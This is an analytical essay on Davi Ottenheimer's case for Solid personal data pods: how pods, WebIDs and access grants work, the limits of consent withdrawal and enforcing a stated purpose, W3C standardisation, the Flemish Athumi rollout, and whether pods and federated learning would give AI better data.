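# Davi Ottenheimer on Solid, personal data stores and user-controlled data for trustworthy AI

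## Ottenheimer's case against centralised data, and how a Solid pod works

Davi Ottenheimer, a security practitioner, argues that people will have good reason to trust AI only when they hold their own data in personal stores, decide who may use it, and can check what others did with it. He proposes using Solid, an open web protocol that separates personal data from the applications that use it. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, started Solid at MIT in 2014. Solid users keep their data in pods (personal online data stores).

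Ottenheimer's distrust of centralised data grew out of his work on databases. According to the biography on the website of his consultancy, flyingpenguin, he formed a team in 2017 to build client-side field-level encryption, which came out in 2019. He did this work at MongoDB, which IANS's faculty profile, *Davi Ottenheimer*, lists among his employers. An application with this feature encrypts individual fields in a record, such as a diagnosis or a card number, before sending them, so the company running the database stores values it cannot read. Ottenheimer told Ethan Zuckerman in *16 Davi Ottenheimer, Inrupt*, an episode of the podcast Reimagining the Internet, that protecting data from whoever runs the service had seemed to him the core issue of the time.

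Bruce Schneier, a well-known cryptographer, then invited him to join Inrupt, which Berners-Lee co-founded to commercialise Solid. Ottenheimer became its Vice President of Trust and Digital Ethics. He still had that title in May 2025, when he signed *Why We're Excited About Solid and MCP* (2025), a post about connecting AI systems to pods. In December 2025, he and Schneier wrote for the company's website again in *MCP's Missing Layer* (2025). Because promoting Solid was part of his paid job at Inrupt, his statements there are poor evidence that he is right, though they are good evidence of what he argues.

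### Captive data

Ottenheimer (2019) opened his December talk, *Whose AIs Are On Your Data?*, with the history of roads. Americans could once walk freely in the street. Then, in his telling, car businesses coined the insult "jaywalking", the insult became a legal term, and blame for collisions moved from drivers to walkers. Whoever controlled the infrastructure wrote the rules for everyone else who used it. He connected this history to AI through the self-driving Uber car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. US accident investigators found that its software could not classify an object as a pedestrian unless the object was near a crosswalk. The case fits his theme because the software's categories matched an old rule about where people may walk, though careless engineering would explain it just as well.

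Ottenheimer thinks a handful of companies hold most of what people produce online, and he calls that data "captive". In an interview with the organisation All Tech Is Human for *CHANGEMAKERS*, during the Covid-19 pandemic, he said that business moved from small firms to the few large ones that survived the dot-com crash. He also said that investors saw technology as a stable financial engine after the mortgage crisis. In his account, the people who then built services on users' own posts and pictures kept those users by making it "difficult to exit".

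Much of that difficulty is technical. The *Linked Web Storage Working Group Charter* (2024), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops the web's standards, says that sign-in, storage, permissions and application are usually tied together, so a user who changes one has to change them all, sometimes losing all past data. The group behind the charter started from Solid and is not a neutral source, but anyone who has tried to move years of photographs between services will recognise the problem.

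Ottenheimer left his audience to extend this argument to AI. On one slide he equated access to data with power, on another he listed the benefits that such access "allegedly" brings to machine learning, and on a third he pointed to the acquisitions of the five largest technology companies. The implied argument is that AI systems learn from data, a few companies hold the data, and their users cannot take it elsewhere, so those companies decide which systems get built and whom they serve. This inference is fair for recommendation, advertising and any assistant that reads a person's mail, because these depend on personal data. It is much weaker for general chatbots, because developers train them largely on public text, and chips and money limit who can build one at least as much as data does.

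His evidence that users are captive is uneven too. He cited a survey in which people "very concerned" about the privacy risks of smart speakers were only 16 percent less likely than the general public to own one, which he took as a sign that they lacked choice. But nobody has to own a smart speaker, and the figure could also describe people who worry a little but like the device more. His Facebook examples are stronger. The company experimented on its users' emotions and only afterwards changed its terms to permit research. It also gave about 60 device makers access to some user data, which the *New York Times* reported included data about users' friends who had never explicitly agreed to share it.

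Ottenheimer makes extreme comparisons. He likened Facebook's data management to the American slave plantations of the 1850s, and the platforms' ownership of people's "digital bodies" to human trafficking. The comparisons supply a premise the rest of the talk needs, that consent means little from someone who cannot leave, so better behaviour by a platform would not fix the problem. But they do not show that losing control of one's records is a harm comparable in kind or size, or that a pod would undo it.

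Ottenheimer's claim about what caused centralisation matters more. He denied that the web naturally tends to monopoly and called centralisation an error, produced by financial conditions that may never recur in the same way. If so, a better protocol might be enough to reverse it. Zuckerman's experience gives reason to doubt this. He had given up running his own web server because he could not keep up with the security patches, and he suggested that the platforms had let in more people but handed control to the platforms' owners. That convenience will still attract people after a new protocol arrives. Ottenheimer partly concedes this, since he expects economies of scale to lead many of them to commercial pod hosts.

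### Signing in to a calendar

Solid addresses captivity by separating the jobs that platforms combine. Suppose a user called Ana keeps a calendar, the example Ottenheimer used in his diagrams. On an ordinary service, one company checks her password, stores her appointments and displays the calendar. With Solid, she can choose a separate identity provider to confirm who she is, a server to hold her pod, and an app to display the calendar. She also has a WebID, a web address that identifies a person, organisation or program, which stays the same whichever app she opens. *How the Solid Protocol Restores Digital Agency* (2025), published on Schneier on Security, gives a reason to separate identity from the rest, arguing that companies have used control of it as a key to market dominance.

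When Ana opens the app, five things happen:

1. The app sends her to her identity provider, where she signs in. The app never handles her password.
2. The identity provider gives the app a token, a signed digital statement that the app can show as proof of who is using it.
3. The app asks the pod's server for a file, say her December appointments. It uses HTTP, the same kind of request that a browser makes for a web page, and attaches the token.
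4. The server checks the token and then looks up the permission list that belongs to the file, which sets out who may do what with it.
5. If the list allows it, the server sends the file and the app displays it. When Ana moves a meeting, the app sends the change back, and the server checks the list again before it writes anything.

An app without valid credentials gets error 401, the web's standard refusal. The Solid Project's *Solid Protocol*, the community's specification, defines reading, writing and appending as separate operations. A program with permission only to append can add information but not remove any. With that permission, Ana's dentist could add a check-up to her calendar but not delete her other appointments. As the owner of the storage, Ana implicitly controls everything in it.

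The check in step 4 applies only to the request, so an app that has read the file can keep a copy. Ottenheimer promises in his slides that Solid applications "won't need to store user data", but this doesn't mean they will be unable to store it.

The app has to interpret the file it receives from the server. For this, Solid uses linked data written in RDF (Resource Description Framework), a format that breaks information into three-part statements, such as (this meeting, starts at, nine o'clock) and (this meeting, has attendee, Ana). The things and the relations between them have web addresses, so programs by different developers can share a definition of "attendee", and a statement in Ana's pod can link to something in a colleague's.

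That works when apps use the same vocabulary. Ottenheimer encouraged this in his 2019 slides, but he also told Datanami in *Berners-Lee Startup Seeks Disruption of the Current Web 2.0 Big Data Paradigm* (2023) that apps can write any kind of data they can imagine to a pod: "It doesn't have to be a particular format." If Ana's calendar app writes appointments in its own format, a second calendar app may find the file and have her permission to open it, but be unable to use it. Ana's data is in her own pod, but she is still tied to the app that wrote it. *What's in a Pod?*, by researchers at Ghent University and the Australian National University, argues that Solid leaves applications to define their own interfaces and that this leads to "fundamental interoperability problems".

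Ottenheimer used chess to show how pods work when two people produce the data together. Each player's moves go into that player's own pod, he told Zuckerman, and neither takes the other's. The app reads from both pods and puts the moves in order. If the players install a different chess app, they can continue from the same position or replay the game from the start, because the record never belonged to the first app. This requires each player to let the other side read the moves, and both apps to support the same notation. If one player closes her pod, the other has access only to their own moves.

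### Solid's standing at W3C

Ana can change her app or her host only if the new one follows the same protocol as the old, so it matters how settled the protocol is. The Solid specification carries a notice that it is "not a W3C Standard nor is it on the W3C Standards Track". It is the work of the W3C Solid Community Group, which W3C hosts and volunteers run. The group's work does not necessarily represent the views of W3C's members or staff. Schneier overstated Solid's status when he called it an "open W3C standard" in *Data Wallets Using the Solid Protocol*, as did Datanami in calling it "W3C-sanctioned". Ottenheimer's 2019 slides contain the safer claim that Solid builds on the standards that made the web successful.

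W3C set up the Linked Web Storage Working Group in September 2024. Under its charter, the group has to define a new protocol, with Solid's listed as an input document, although Inrupt announced that the group would "standardize the Solid protocol". According to *Solid26*, an overview of the Solid community's spring 2026 release, the W3C standard will probably cover a subset of what Solid does, with some changes that break compatibility.

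In Solid, a file's address shows which folder holds it, so an app can find the folder by trimming the address. The draft of *Linked Web Storage Protocol 1.0* that W3C published on 23 November 2026 drops this rule, and apps written to the new protocol should not infer a file's location from its address. W3C also allows a server to require a particular identity provider. A host that did so would recombine storage and identity, which Solid separates.

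Under its 2024 charter, the group was to finish a standard, which W3C calls a Recommendation, by 8 September 2026. It published its first public draft on 31 March 2026, about a year late, and the November text is still a Working Draft, which W3C warns readers to cite only as work in progress. The group's September request for a new charter, W3C's *Linked Web Storage Working Group Charter* (2026), described the first one as "aggressively optimistic". The group now hopes to reach Candidate Recommendation in late 2026 or early 2027, a stage that the original timetable placed two steps before a finished standard. Until then, developers who want a fixed version can build on Solid26, which uses version 0.11.0 of the Solid Protocol. The Open Data Institute, the steward of the Solid project, coordinates that release.

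In October 2026 reviewers from W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which examines new web designs, objected to the proposed charter because it drops the guarantee that conforming products will work with one another. Sarven Capadisli, who drafted the review, warned of clusters of implementations that cannot communicate with each other. He is an editor of the Solid Protocol and may well prefer the older design, but his concern does not depend on that preference. It bears directly on captivity, because if such clusters form, Ana could move her calendar out of a platform and into a pod, then find that only the apps and hosts in one cluster can use it.

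## Consent, ownership and who runs the pod

A pod lets Ana decide who may read her calendar, but this helps her only if she can later change her mind. Ottenheimer thinks people can't do that on most of the web, a problem he described to Datanami in 2023 as "the graveyard of past consents." They agree to a company's terms once, the agreement lasts indefinitely, and years later they don't know which consents they gave or how to withdraw them.

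In his interview with All Tech Is Human, Ottenheimer asked for "an off button and a reset button for big data". The off button withdraws permission from whoever is using the data. The reset button, which he explains less clearly, seems to let a person replace what others have recorded about her with her own authoritative version.

He compares the off button to cancelling a payment card. A customer who no longer trusts a merchant gets a new card number and carries on shopping. Cancelling takes effect at once in both cases, because a merchant needs the bank's approval for each new charge and an app needs the pod server's approval for each new read. The comparison fails for data that has already been copied, because a thief can't use a cancelled card number, but a copied diagnosis is just as useful after access is withdrawn.

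His reset button does more than delete data. On Reimagining the Internet, he said pods would take people from a right to delete to a "right to be understood". Suppose he asks IKEA for pink couches and the next day the store offers him pink chairs. If he could only delete the record, the store would stop guessing wrongly but know nothing about him. With a pod, he could explain that the couches were for his father, who likes pink, and that today he is shopping for himself.

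Ottenheimer and Schneier (2025), in *The Return to Identity-First Architecture*, which also ran on Schneier on Security, add that deletion has limited value because the law requires some data processing and people want services that need more. Correcting companies' records one by one doesn't work well either. They cite the journalist Julia Angwin, who sent corrections to the major data brokers and found that many of the errors came back within six months. A correction stored in a pod would stay there, but brokers wouldn't have to check it. IKEA would still have its own log of the couch search, and nothing in Solid makes a store use the customer's version instead.

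### What an access grant controls

Inrupt lets a pod's owner allow or cut off access to data through access grants, which are recorded permissions for a named party to use specified data. Under the procedure in Inrupt's *Access Requests and Grants*, a person or program sends the owner a request that lists the files it wants, what it wants to do with them and why. The owner approves or refuses, and the server records the answer as a verifiable credential, a digitally signed statement that other programs can check. In Inrupt's example, a photo-printing website asks to read three pictures. Once the owner agrees, the site can fetch them, and the server checks the grant when the site requests the pictures.

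Ottenheimer and Schneier give a medical example. A patient referred by her doctor to a cardiologist shares her cardiac records and some essential background for a limited time, and she can add data the specialist would not normally see, such as what she eats. The cardiologist writes the findings directly into her pod with a cryptographic signature that confirms the writer's medical credentials. When the relationship ends, the patient keeps all the data and the doctor loses direct access to it.

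If Ana were the patient, her grant would have the terms below. The pod's server can enforce some of them, but others depend on what the cardiologist does.

| Term | Ana's grant | What the server enforces | What depends on the cardiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The cardiologist's WebID | It refuses anyone without permission | Not passing the files on |
| Data | Her folder of cardiac records | It refuses requests for other folders | Not combining the records with data from elsewhere |
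| Actions | Read records, append findings | It refuses edits and deletions | Writing accurate findings |
| Duration | Until 31 March | It refuses requests after that date | Deleting copies by then |
| Purpose | Diagnosis | Nothing | Using the records only for diagnosis |
| Withdrawal | Any day Ana chooses | It refuses later requests | Deleting copies already made |

Purpose is the weakest term in an access grant. According to Inrupt's *Access Grants Endpoint*, the grant links to a document describing the purpose. A server can check a WebID or a date against the grant, but it cannot detect whether the cardiologist later uses a heart scan to diagnose Ana or to train a commercial product. So Ottenheimer and Schneier go too far when they write that, with Solid, users' intentions are "reliably enforced across the entire ecosystem".

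Ana can also share too much by choosing the wrong folder. By default, a grant for a folder covers everything inside it. If she shares "Health" instead of "Health/Cardiac", the cardiologist can read her psychiatric notes too.

Access grants are also "currently only available in ESS", the Enterprise Solid Server that Inrupt sells, according to the company's developer guide, *Solid Access Grants*. Other Solid servers have the permission lists that Ana's calendar app relied on, but if she moved her pod to one of them, she might have to recreate her time limits and recorded purposes by other means.

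### What withdrawal leaves behind

Suppose Ana withdraws the grant in February. The server then refuses the cardiologist's requests, but the clinic still has any scan it downloaded, the risk score it calculated and the letter it sent to her insurer. It may have a legal duty to keep them. If a company has used the scan to train an AI model, removing it from the model is harder still.

In *Personal information management systems*, Janssen, Cobbe and Singh (2020) examined personal data stores in general, with Inrupt's as one example, and found the same problem. These products can show users what happens inside the store and, at best, govern the transfer to the first recipient. If that recipient shares the data with someone else, the user has little way of finding out.

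Contracts can fill part of the gap. Mydex, which also offers personal data stores, forbids app developers to pass on users' data unless the app's notice expressly allows it. Such a rule is hard to enforce because operators usually avoid having direct access to people's stores. An operator that looked inside to catch violations would be building a back door, and one that earns money from app developers has a reason not to search thoroughly.

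Ottenheimer and Schneier seem to accept that protecting personal data depends partly on the law. In their insurance example, a patient gives an insurer temporary access to the records behind a claim, and they say the insurer should not keep the information longer than is safe "under privacy regulations". That expectation is sensible, but it relies on the regulator rather than the pod.

The law can also allow organisations to use data after a person has switched off access. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent is only one of several grounds for using personal data. A tax office can rely on a legal obligation, and a bank looking for fraud may be able to rely on its legitimate interests, whether or not the person agrees. Janssen and colleagues found that designers of personal data stores had rarely considered these cases. Using a pod doesn't ensure compliance with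 the law either. *Assessing the Solid Protocol in Relation to Security & Privacy Obligations* (2022) argues that Solid shifts legal duties onto pod users, hosts and app providers, and that the protocol should contain privacy protections so that each host doesn't have to invent its own.

*A Blockchain-driven Architecture for Usage Control in Solid* (2023) proposes a way to control the recipient's copy as well. Only approved programs running in protected hardware could request the data, and the hardware would delete the copy after a set time, such as a week. This could make a deletion date enforceable, but the cardiologist could still remember the diagnosis, and Solid doesn't require such hardware.

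### Who owns a footstep?

So far Ana's records have been clearly hers, but a lot of personal data involves several people. On Reimagining the Internet, Ottenheimer complained to Zuckerman about schools that want to sell the data from fitness trackers that students wear on the basketball court. He said no school claims to own an essay because a student typed it on a computer, so why should a school own the record of a student's footsteps?

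Zuckerman agreed that the schools' assumption was strange, but pointed out that the student is playing with other people, and that they and whoever provides the court might also have some claim to those steps. He had the same worry about a jam session in which three musicians play with an AI saxophonist.

Ottenheimer conceded the point and said lawyers and courts would have to settle it, as they already do when couples divorce. He suggested that much depends on who collects the information. Data from a sensor on the sports court may belong to the school, while data from one the student wears may belong to the student.

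This concession weakens his argument more than he seems to notice. Facebook's servers record what people do on Facebook, so if data belongs to whoever owns the sensor, Facebook has a good claim to the data that Ottenheimer wants to move into pods. To avoid this, he needs some other principle, perhaps that a person has a claim to any record about them, no matter who made it. But then the other players also have a claim, and he still has to answer Zuckerman's question.

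His better reply is that Solid can represent people separately or together, which he says today's technology cannot do. That works for his chess game, but it doesn't help much with a group photograph or a video from Ana's doorbell, neither of which can be divided among the people in it. Until a court rules, somebody has to control the file, and Solid gives that control to the owner of the storage, so Ana would decide who sees footage of her neighbours. Janssen and colleagues note that the neighbours may have legal rights over such data too, but that they had hardly any way to exercise those rights through data stores.

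### Who sets the permissions?

Zuckerman also doubted that people would cope with all these choices, since Solid implies far more sophisticated permissions than most are used to. Ottenheimer answered that people can choose their place on a spectrum, from typing in a box and clicking send to trusting only servers they built themselves. The same person might want to think about nothing when playing soccer and control everything at work.

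This is a fair description of what people want. But if someone doesn't want to think about permissions, somebody else must set them. Careful users will make mistakes too. In the medical example, Ana has to know which of her records matter to a cardiologist. Some antidepressants affect heart rhythm, so she may put herself at risk if she keeps her psychiatric prescriptions private.

Janssen and colleagues think the approach places too great a burden on individuals, who need technical knowledge and some grasp of data protection to use a data store well. A user may let an app build a detailed profile of her without realising that someone could use it to manipulate her. The researchers also worry that feeling in control will make people share more data, an effect that some vendors advertise to businesses.

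Their paper bases its argument on the design of these products and does not test how people use them, and Microsoft funded part of the work. The argument will still seem plausible to anyone who has clicked "accept all" just to dismiss a cookie banner. They mention one remedy that would fit Ottenheimer's spectrum well, which is for a civil society group to publish default permissions that its supporters could adopt. Ana would still be trusting someone else's judgement, but she could switch to another group's defaults without moving her data.

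The company that hosts a pod is the most likely to set its defaults. Ottenheimer sees no conflict between home-made pods and "monolithic cloud services", as long as people can move between them. That condition matters because a host that people cannot leave would have much the same power over them as a platform does now.

Even an honest host may have interests that differ from Ana's. Janssen and colleagues list charging organisations for each data transaction as one way for operators to make money, and a host that did this would earn more whenever its users shared more. App developers could also gain power. In the paper's words, "decentralising processing does not necessarily imply decentralising power." A developer whose app reads a million pods can find patterns that no pod owner could see in her own.

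People may also have too many hosts. Ottenheimer and Schneier promise "a single source of truth" for each person's information, but *Data Portability Revisited* (2026) predicts that people will have several pods from different organisations, each with its own copies of their data. If Ana's hospital, bank and broadcaster each give her a pod, she may have to correct her address in three more places.

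### From six million citizens to pods in use

Inrupt has pursued large institutions first. When Zuckerman asked why a company devoted to the individual was pursuing Indian Railways and Britain's National Health Service (NHS), Ottenheimer said that the railway had come to Inrupt with a billion people to move, and that he might not live long enough to sign them up one at a time. He also thought it would be wrong to turn away the NHS to look for a few thousand app developers. Working through institutions reaches people quickly, but it lets the institution choose the host and the defaults. In his 2021 answer, Ottenheimer described interest from these institutions but did not indicate that any passengers or patients were using pods.

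In *More privacy than ever*, the government of Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, promised citizens vaults where they could keep all their data and choose who saw it and for how long. The region set up a public company, Athumi, which bought Inrupt's server software and launched in May 2023. According to Belga's *Flemish government launches data company Athumi*, citizens would get their vaults through itsme, an existing identity app, rather than directly from Athumi. In October 2023, Datanami wrote that Flanders was hosting pods for its 6 million citizens.

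The six million figure is roughly the population there, not a count of pods. Even a count of pods would be weak evidence that people control their data, because a government can create a pod for every citizen without any of them opening it. Better evidence would be how many people have granted access to any of their data, and how many have ever withdrawn that access.

Athumi's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2023* (2024), describes one real use, a service with the recruitment company Randstad that let job applicants share a certified digital copy of their diploma for a particular application. The report also gives much larger totals, 5,332 connected companies and 913,000 transactions, but these cover Athumi's other platforms, which handle things like property records and maps of underground cables. The same caution applies to the 13,396 organisations and 23 million transactions in Athumi's June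 presentation, *Sovereign Data Spaces* (2026). In that presentation, Athumi called pods "a powerful building block" but "not a silver bullet", and referred to pods controlled by the government and by the media sector.

Drimble's *Elke Vlaming een datakluis* (2026) summarizes an October 2026 article in the Belgian newspaper De Tijd, which reported that Athumi still had no vault ready after three years and tens of millions in starting capital, and that its losses were growing. This seems to conflict with a diploma service that Athumi described as live in 2023. Perhaps De Tijd meant the general vault for every citizen, which is more than a service for sharing a diploma with a recruiter.

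## Whether pods would give AI better data

Ottenheimer thinks AI systems would have better data, and fewer chances to misuse it, if every Flemish citizen did get a vault. His central claim is that AI security depends on integrity, a neglected property, and that people who control their own data will keep it accurate.

Ottenheimer (2023) made this case for Inrupt in August, in *Gen AI will fail until we hold it accountable*. He defined data integrity as an assurance that data stays accurate, consistent and reliable throughout its life, and he split the problem into quality, bias, confidentiality and governance. He proposed Solid as the solution to all four. He argued that owners would clean their data and that RDF would give developers a regular format. Pods would make it cheaper to collect data from a wide range of people, access controls would protect against tampering, and the owner's consent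 would make each use traceable. The point about RDF is hard to reconcile with what he told Datanami two months later, that apps can write data to a pod in any format.

He and Schneier developed the idea in two essays in 2025. Schneier on Security's *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity*, which first appeared in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, places it in a history of the web. Availability came first, in the 1990s, because people wanted information online. Confidentiality mattered most when platforms began gathering personal data. Ottenheimer and Schneier argue that integrity will matter most once AI agents act for people. Schneier on Security's *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity*, written for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, suggests that owners will keep their data accurate because they will look after it "like homeowners who care deeply about maintaining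 the property they own".

### Homeowners and sellers

Pods could plausibly give AI better data when people benefit from keeping that data accurate. Ana will correct her address because she wants her parcels to arrive. But she gains nothing by correcting a wrong step count, and if she smokes and wants cheap life insurance, she gains by leaving out the smoking.

*Solid Pods Tackle AI Information Integrity Threats*, a post on Ottenheimer's blog flyingpenguin, suggests that people will also have an incentive to contribute more reliable data because they keep control over how others use it. That control may make them more willing to share, but it doesn't remove the smoker's reason to lie. Neither this post nor the Inrupt post includes any measurement of how accurate people's own records are.

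Digital signatures solve part of the problem. When Ana's university issues her diploma, it uses a secret key to compute a code from the text, and anyone with the matching public key can check that code. If Ana changes a grade, the check fails. The signature shows who issued the diploma and that nobody has altered it, but the university could still have recorded the wrong grade. Ana also chooses which credentials to show, so an employer may see the degree she finished without learning about the one she failed. And Ana is the only issuer for much of the information that would be useful to an AI assistant, such as her diet or her taste in furniture.

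### Four kinds of integrity

Ottenheimer and Schneier use the word "integrity" in a narrow and a broad sense. In the Spectrum essay they define it as a guarantee that nobody modifies data without authorisation and that people can verify every transformation. In the ACM essay it also covers accuracy, completeness and quality. Pods are much better at providing the narrow kind, because permissions and signatures guard against tampering, but an AI system also needs the data to be correct.

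The Spectrum essay divides integrity into four kinds, one of which is input integrity, the quality and authenticity of the data entering a system. Its example is Facebook's global outage in 2021, which began with a single mistaken command. A pod's server can check who is writing a record, and a signature can confirm where the record came from, but neither would catch an authorised person entering incorrect data.

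Processing integrity means turning inputs into outputs correctly. For example, in 2003 a control-room process failed to refresh, and the resulting blackout affected 55 million people in the United States and Canada. Pods help least with this kind of integrity because they mainly store files. *Scalable and Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Data Generation on Decentralised Web*, a 2023 paper that builds on Solid, lists the "lack of computation capability in Solid Pods" as a limitation of the protocol, so its design relies on outside agents for computing.

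This is a serious gap for AI, because a model can read the correct appointment in Ana's calendar and still tell her the wrong day. Ottenheimer and Schneier concede in the ACM essay that training can introduce new integrity problems "even with clean data". An assistant with access to Ana's calendar will still make fewer mistakes about her day than one that has to guess, but a pod can't fix the mistakes that remain. A reader who commented below the essay therefore went too far in saying that with generative AI it "doesn't matter what goes in", since some of the output will be garbage anyway.

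The third kind, storage integrity, is the correctness of data while a system keeps or transmits it. In 2023 the US Federal Aviation Administration halted all departing flights because of a corrupted database file. A pod's server refuses unauthorised edits, and if a signed record is changed, its signature no longer matches. The essay also recommends distributed storage, so that one failure can't destroy everything. Pods spread a population's data over many stores, but Ana still depends on her host's backups for a second copy of hers.

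Contextual integrity requires information to flow only in ways that fit the setting in which someone gave it. A smart speaker violates it by listening to family conversations and using them to build advertising profiles. An access grant can state the purpose of sharing, but the server can't enforce it. Contextual integrity comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who was sceptical of personal data stores. *A Critical Look at Decentralized Personal Data Architectures* (2012), which she wrote with Narayanan, Barocas and others, tried to explain why such systems had "seen little adoption" and questioned whether they were desirable at all. The paper predates Solid.

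Of these four failures, only the smart speaker involves personal data. A sidebar to the Spectrum essay adds ten more, including the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost because one program calculated thrust in pound-seconds and another read the results as newton-seconds. Linked data with explicit units might have helped, but a personal data store would not have. The sidebar also lists biased pictures of chief executives as a contextual failure, though the bias has little to do with where information flows. The examples show that bad data and bad processing cause expensive disasters, but pods would prevent hardly any of them.

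### CVs and fake videos

Ottenheimer (2024) made more specific promises in *Top 3 AI Breaches & How to Avoid Them*. Amazon scrapped an AI recruiting tool in 2018 because it was biased against women. The tool had learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and Ottenheimer argued that current CVs from people's pods would reduce such bias. He added that Flanders had launched a service where every citizen could store a CV, so employers should expect to be able to request "millions of current and new resumes". More than two years later, De Tijd reported that Athumi still had no general vault ready.

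Even with working vaults, an employer would see only the CVs that people chose to share. Suppose 500 men and 500 women are looking for work, and 60 percent of the men but only 30 percent of the women let the employer train AI on their CVs. The employer gets 300 CVs from men and 150 from women. Women are half of the job seekers but a third of the data, even if every CV is accurate. Pods might make it easier to ask more women, but the employer would first have to notice that they were underrepresented.

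A hiring model also needs examples of good candidates. These often come from the company's past decisions, which are in its files and not in the applicants' pods. If the company's managers used to favour men, a model trained on new CVs and those decisions can pick up the same preference.

In the same post, Ottenheimer also wrote that people could easily flag AI-generated content with no authenticated source as not coming from a pod, and so treat it as "untrusted or anonymous". One of his examples is a fake video of a candidate in Chicago's mayoral race. The real candidate could use a pod to publish signed speeches for voters to check. But while most genuine videos are also unsigned, a missing signature is only weak evidence that a video is fake.

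If 50 of 1,000 election videos are fake and 2 percent of the 950 genuine ones come from pods, checking for pods clears 19 videos and leaves 981 under suspicion. Fakes make up 5.1 percent of those 981, compared with 5 percent of the original 1,000. Flagging videos that don't come from pods would become useful only if nearly everyone published from pods, and by then forgers would have pods too.

### Training a model without collecting the data

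Ottenheimer also thinks pods would suit AI training. Developers usually copy data to one place and train models there. In federated learning, they send the model to where the data is, train it there and collect only the resulting updates. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) dates the technique to 2016 and lists next-word prediction on Android phones among Google's uses of it.

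A coordinator then combines the updates, usually by federated averaging, which gives more weight to whoever trained on more records. For a single number in the model and three pods, the calculation is:

w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Here w₁ is the value that the first pod sends back, n₁ is the number of records it trained on, and w is the new shared value. If three pods with the same number of records send back 2, 4 and 9, the new value is 5. If the third has twice as many records as each of the others, the new value is 6. The coordinator does this for every number in the model, sends the result back to the pods and starts another round.

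The updates can still reveal something about the data behind them. A common defence, differential privacy, limits the size of each update and adds random noise. This works better for hospitals than for pods, which each hold one person's records. In an interview for the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Scalability challenges in privacy preserving federated learning* (2024), Mat Weldon of Britain's Office for National Statistics described a "reverse scalability challenge", in which methods that work on large chunks of data don't scale well to small ones. The leading method of adding noise blurs updates so much that it needs very large amounts of data.

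### The Oxford research

In his 2023 interview with Datanami, besides discussing privacy, Ottenheimer said that "the latest research out of Oxford" showed higher speed and performance when developers distribute the data. He accepted that a big central dataset would be faster at first, but said it would become inaccurate and too unwieldy to clean as it grew.

Neither Ottenheimer nor Datanami named the study, so it isn't possible to tell which one he meant. The anonymous blogger paserbyp (2023) reposted much of the interview in *Web 3.0* and linked to an academic paper, but gave no sign that the link came from Ottenheimer.

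*Libertas* (Zhao, Goel and colleagues, 2023) is the closest match in people and timing. Most of the researchers, including Berners-Lee, were at Oxford. Their system lets pod owners compute a joint result without revealing their data to one another. Uber drivers, for instance, could work out their average pay before negotiating, without sharing their payslips. Each driver chooses which agents to trust with the encryption and the computation. The researchers found that the computing resources needed grew in proportion to the number of people contributing data, which is good for this kind of cryptography. They presented the system as an advance in privacy and scalability, which does not mean it outperforms a central database.

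Another Oxford team did report better performance, but against a different baseline. It sent hospitals cheap, ready-to-use microcomputers for federated learning, according to Oxford University Hospitals. *Researchers develop easy-to-deploy federated learning system that safeguards patient data* (2024), from the NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre, reports that the federated model performed 27.6 percent better than models from single hospitals. The news came out three months after the interview, and the comparison doesn't show how a model trained on all the hospitals' pooled data would have performed.

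The best support for Ottenheimer came later still, in *The Future of Large Language Model Pre-training is Federated* (2024), which found that the gap between federated and central training shrank as language models grew, and that large federated models could even do better. In the initial experiments, though, each participant had a similar mix of text, while the data in people's pods would differ far more.

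### Recent comparisons

Only one of the recent tests comes from a project built around Solid. In *Toward Trustworthy Personal AI*, Spadea, Carta and colleagues (2026) proposed a "Sovereign Agentic Web" in which AI agents work from people's pods and improve a shared model through federated learning. They predicted financial distress from a US national survey. The table below gives their results alongside those of two other projects. *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trained three robot-control models across eight clients. *Med-MMFL* (2026) compared several federated methods on medical data, and the table shows the best of those methods.

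| Task and measure | Federated (%) | Central (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial distress, F1 | 42.2 | 42.4 | −0.2 |
| Financial distress, AUC | 71.4 | 74.1 | −2.7 |
| Robot control with π0.5, success rate | 97.50 | 97.00 | +0.50 |
| Robot control with GR00T N1.7, success rate | 91.00 | 96.75 | −5.75 |
| Robot control with SmolVLA, success rate | 75.25 | 90.00 | −14.75 |
| Brain tumour scans, overlap with the correct outline | 84.05 | 84.90 | −0.85 |
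| Chest X-rays, AUC | 84.78 | 92.38 | −7.60 |

F1 combines the share of a model's alarms that are correct with the share of real cases it finds, and AUC measures how well it ranks real cases above the others. Central training did better in six of the seven rows, sometimes by very little. The robot researchers note that π0.5 had already learned from more than 10,000 hours of robot data and needed only small updates, which may explain why its performance did not drop.

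Federated learning sometimes does better than central training. In *Safeguarding Privacy* (2026), which tried to detect mind-wandering in online students, it fitted the training data more closely and gave steadier results. On this evidence, Ottenheimer's claim is wrong as a general rule, but it isn't absurd.

He could make a better argument from another of Spadea and colleagues' results. Models trained on one US state's data had an average F1 score of 33.31 percent, well below the federated model's 42.2. If people would never agree to put their financial records in one database, the realistic alternative to federated learning is often a model trained on much less data. Federated learning has a smaller advantage for institutions that already have plenty of data. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026), which used records from three institutions, found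 that federated averaging came close to central training but didn't consistently beat models trained on all of an institution's own data.

None of this work has tested pods yet. Spadea and colleagues ran their experiments before fully integrating Solid. They say the survey responses were in separate simulated pods. But they also call the method "cross-silo", which means learning across a few large data holders, and compare it with single-state models, so the participants were probably states, not individuals. *MyDigiTwin* (2025), a project on heart disease risk, simulated three data holders by splitting one dataset, and its researchers acknowledged that this doesn't reproduce the differences between real institutions.

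Dividing data among more participants can also make it less useful. In a 2023 poster on data from the solar cycle, Svoboda held back 40 percent of the data and then returned it in portions. The first portion improved the model about three times as much when one participant received all of it as when several shared it. With pods, millions of participants would each have a little data.

Ottenheimer's point about stale data is more convincing. He remembers large retailers copying data from one database to another until it was out of date, and says that even seven-day-old data is too old. A shop that reads Ana's address from her pod gets the current one, provided she has updated it. But he also calls the pod model "inherently high performance", which is doubtful for queries about many people at once. According to *Evaluation of Link Traversal Query Execution over Decentralized Environments with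 Structural Assumptions* (2023), developers designed existing methods of querying several sources for about ten large ones, whereas Solid involves millions of small ones.

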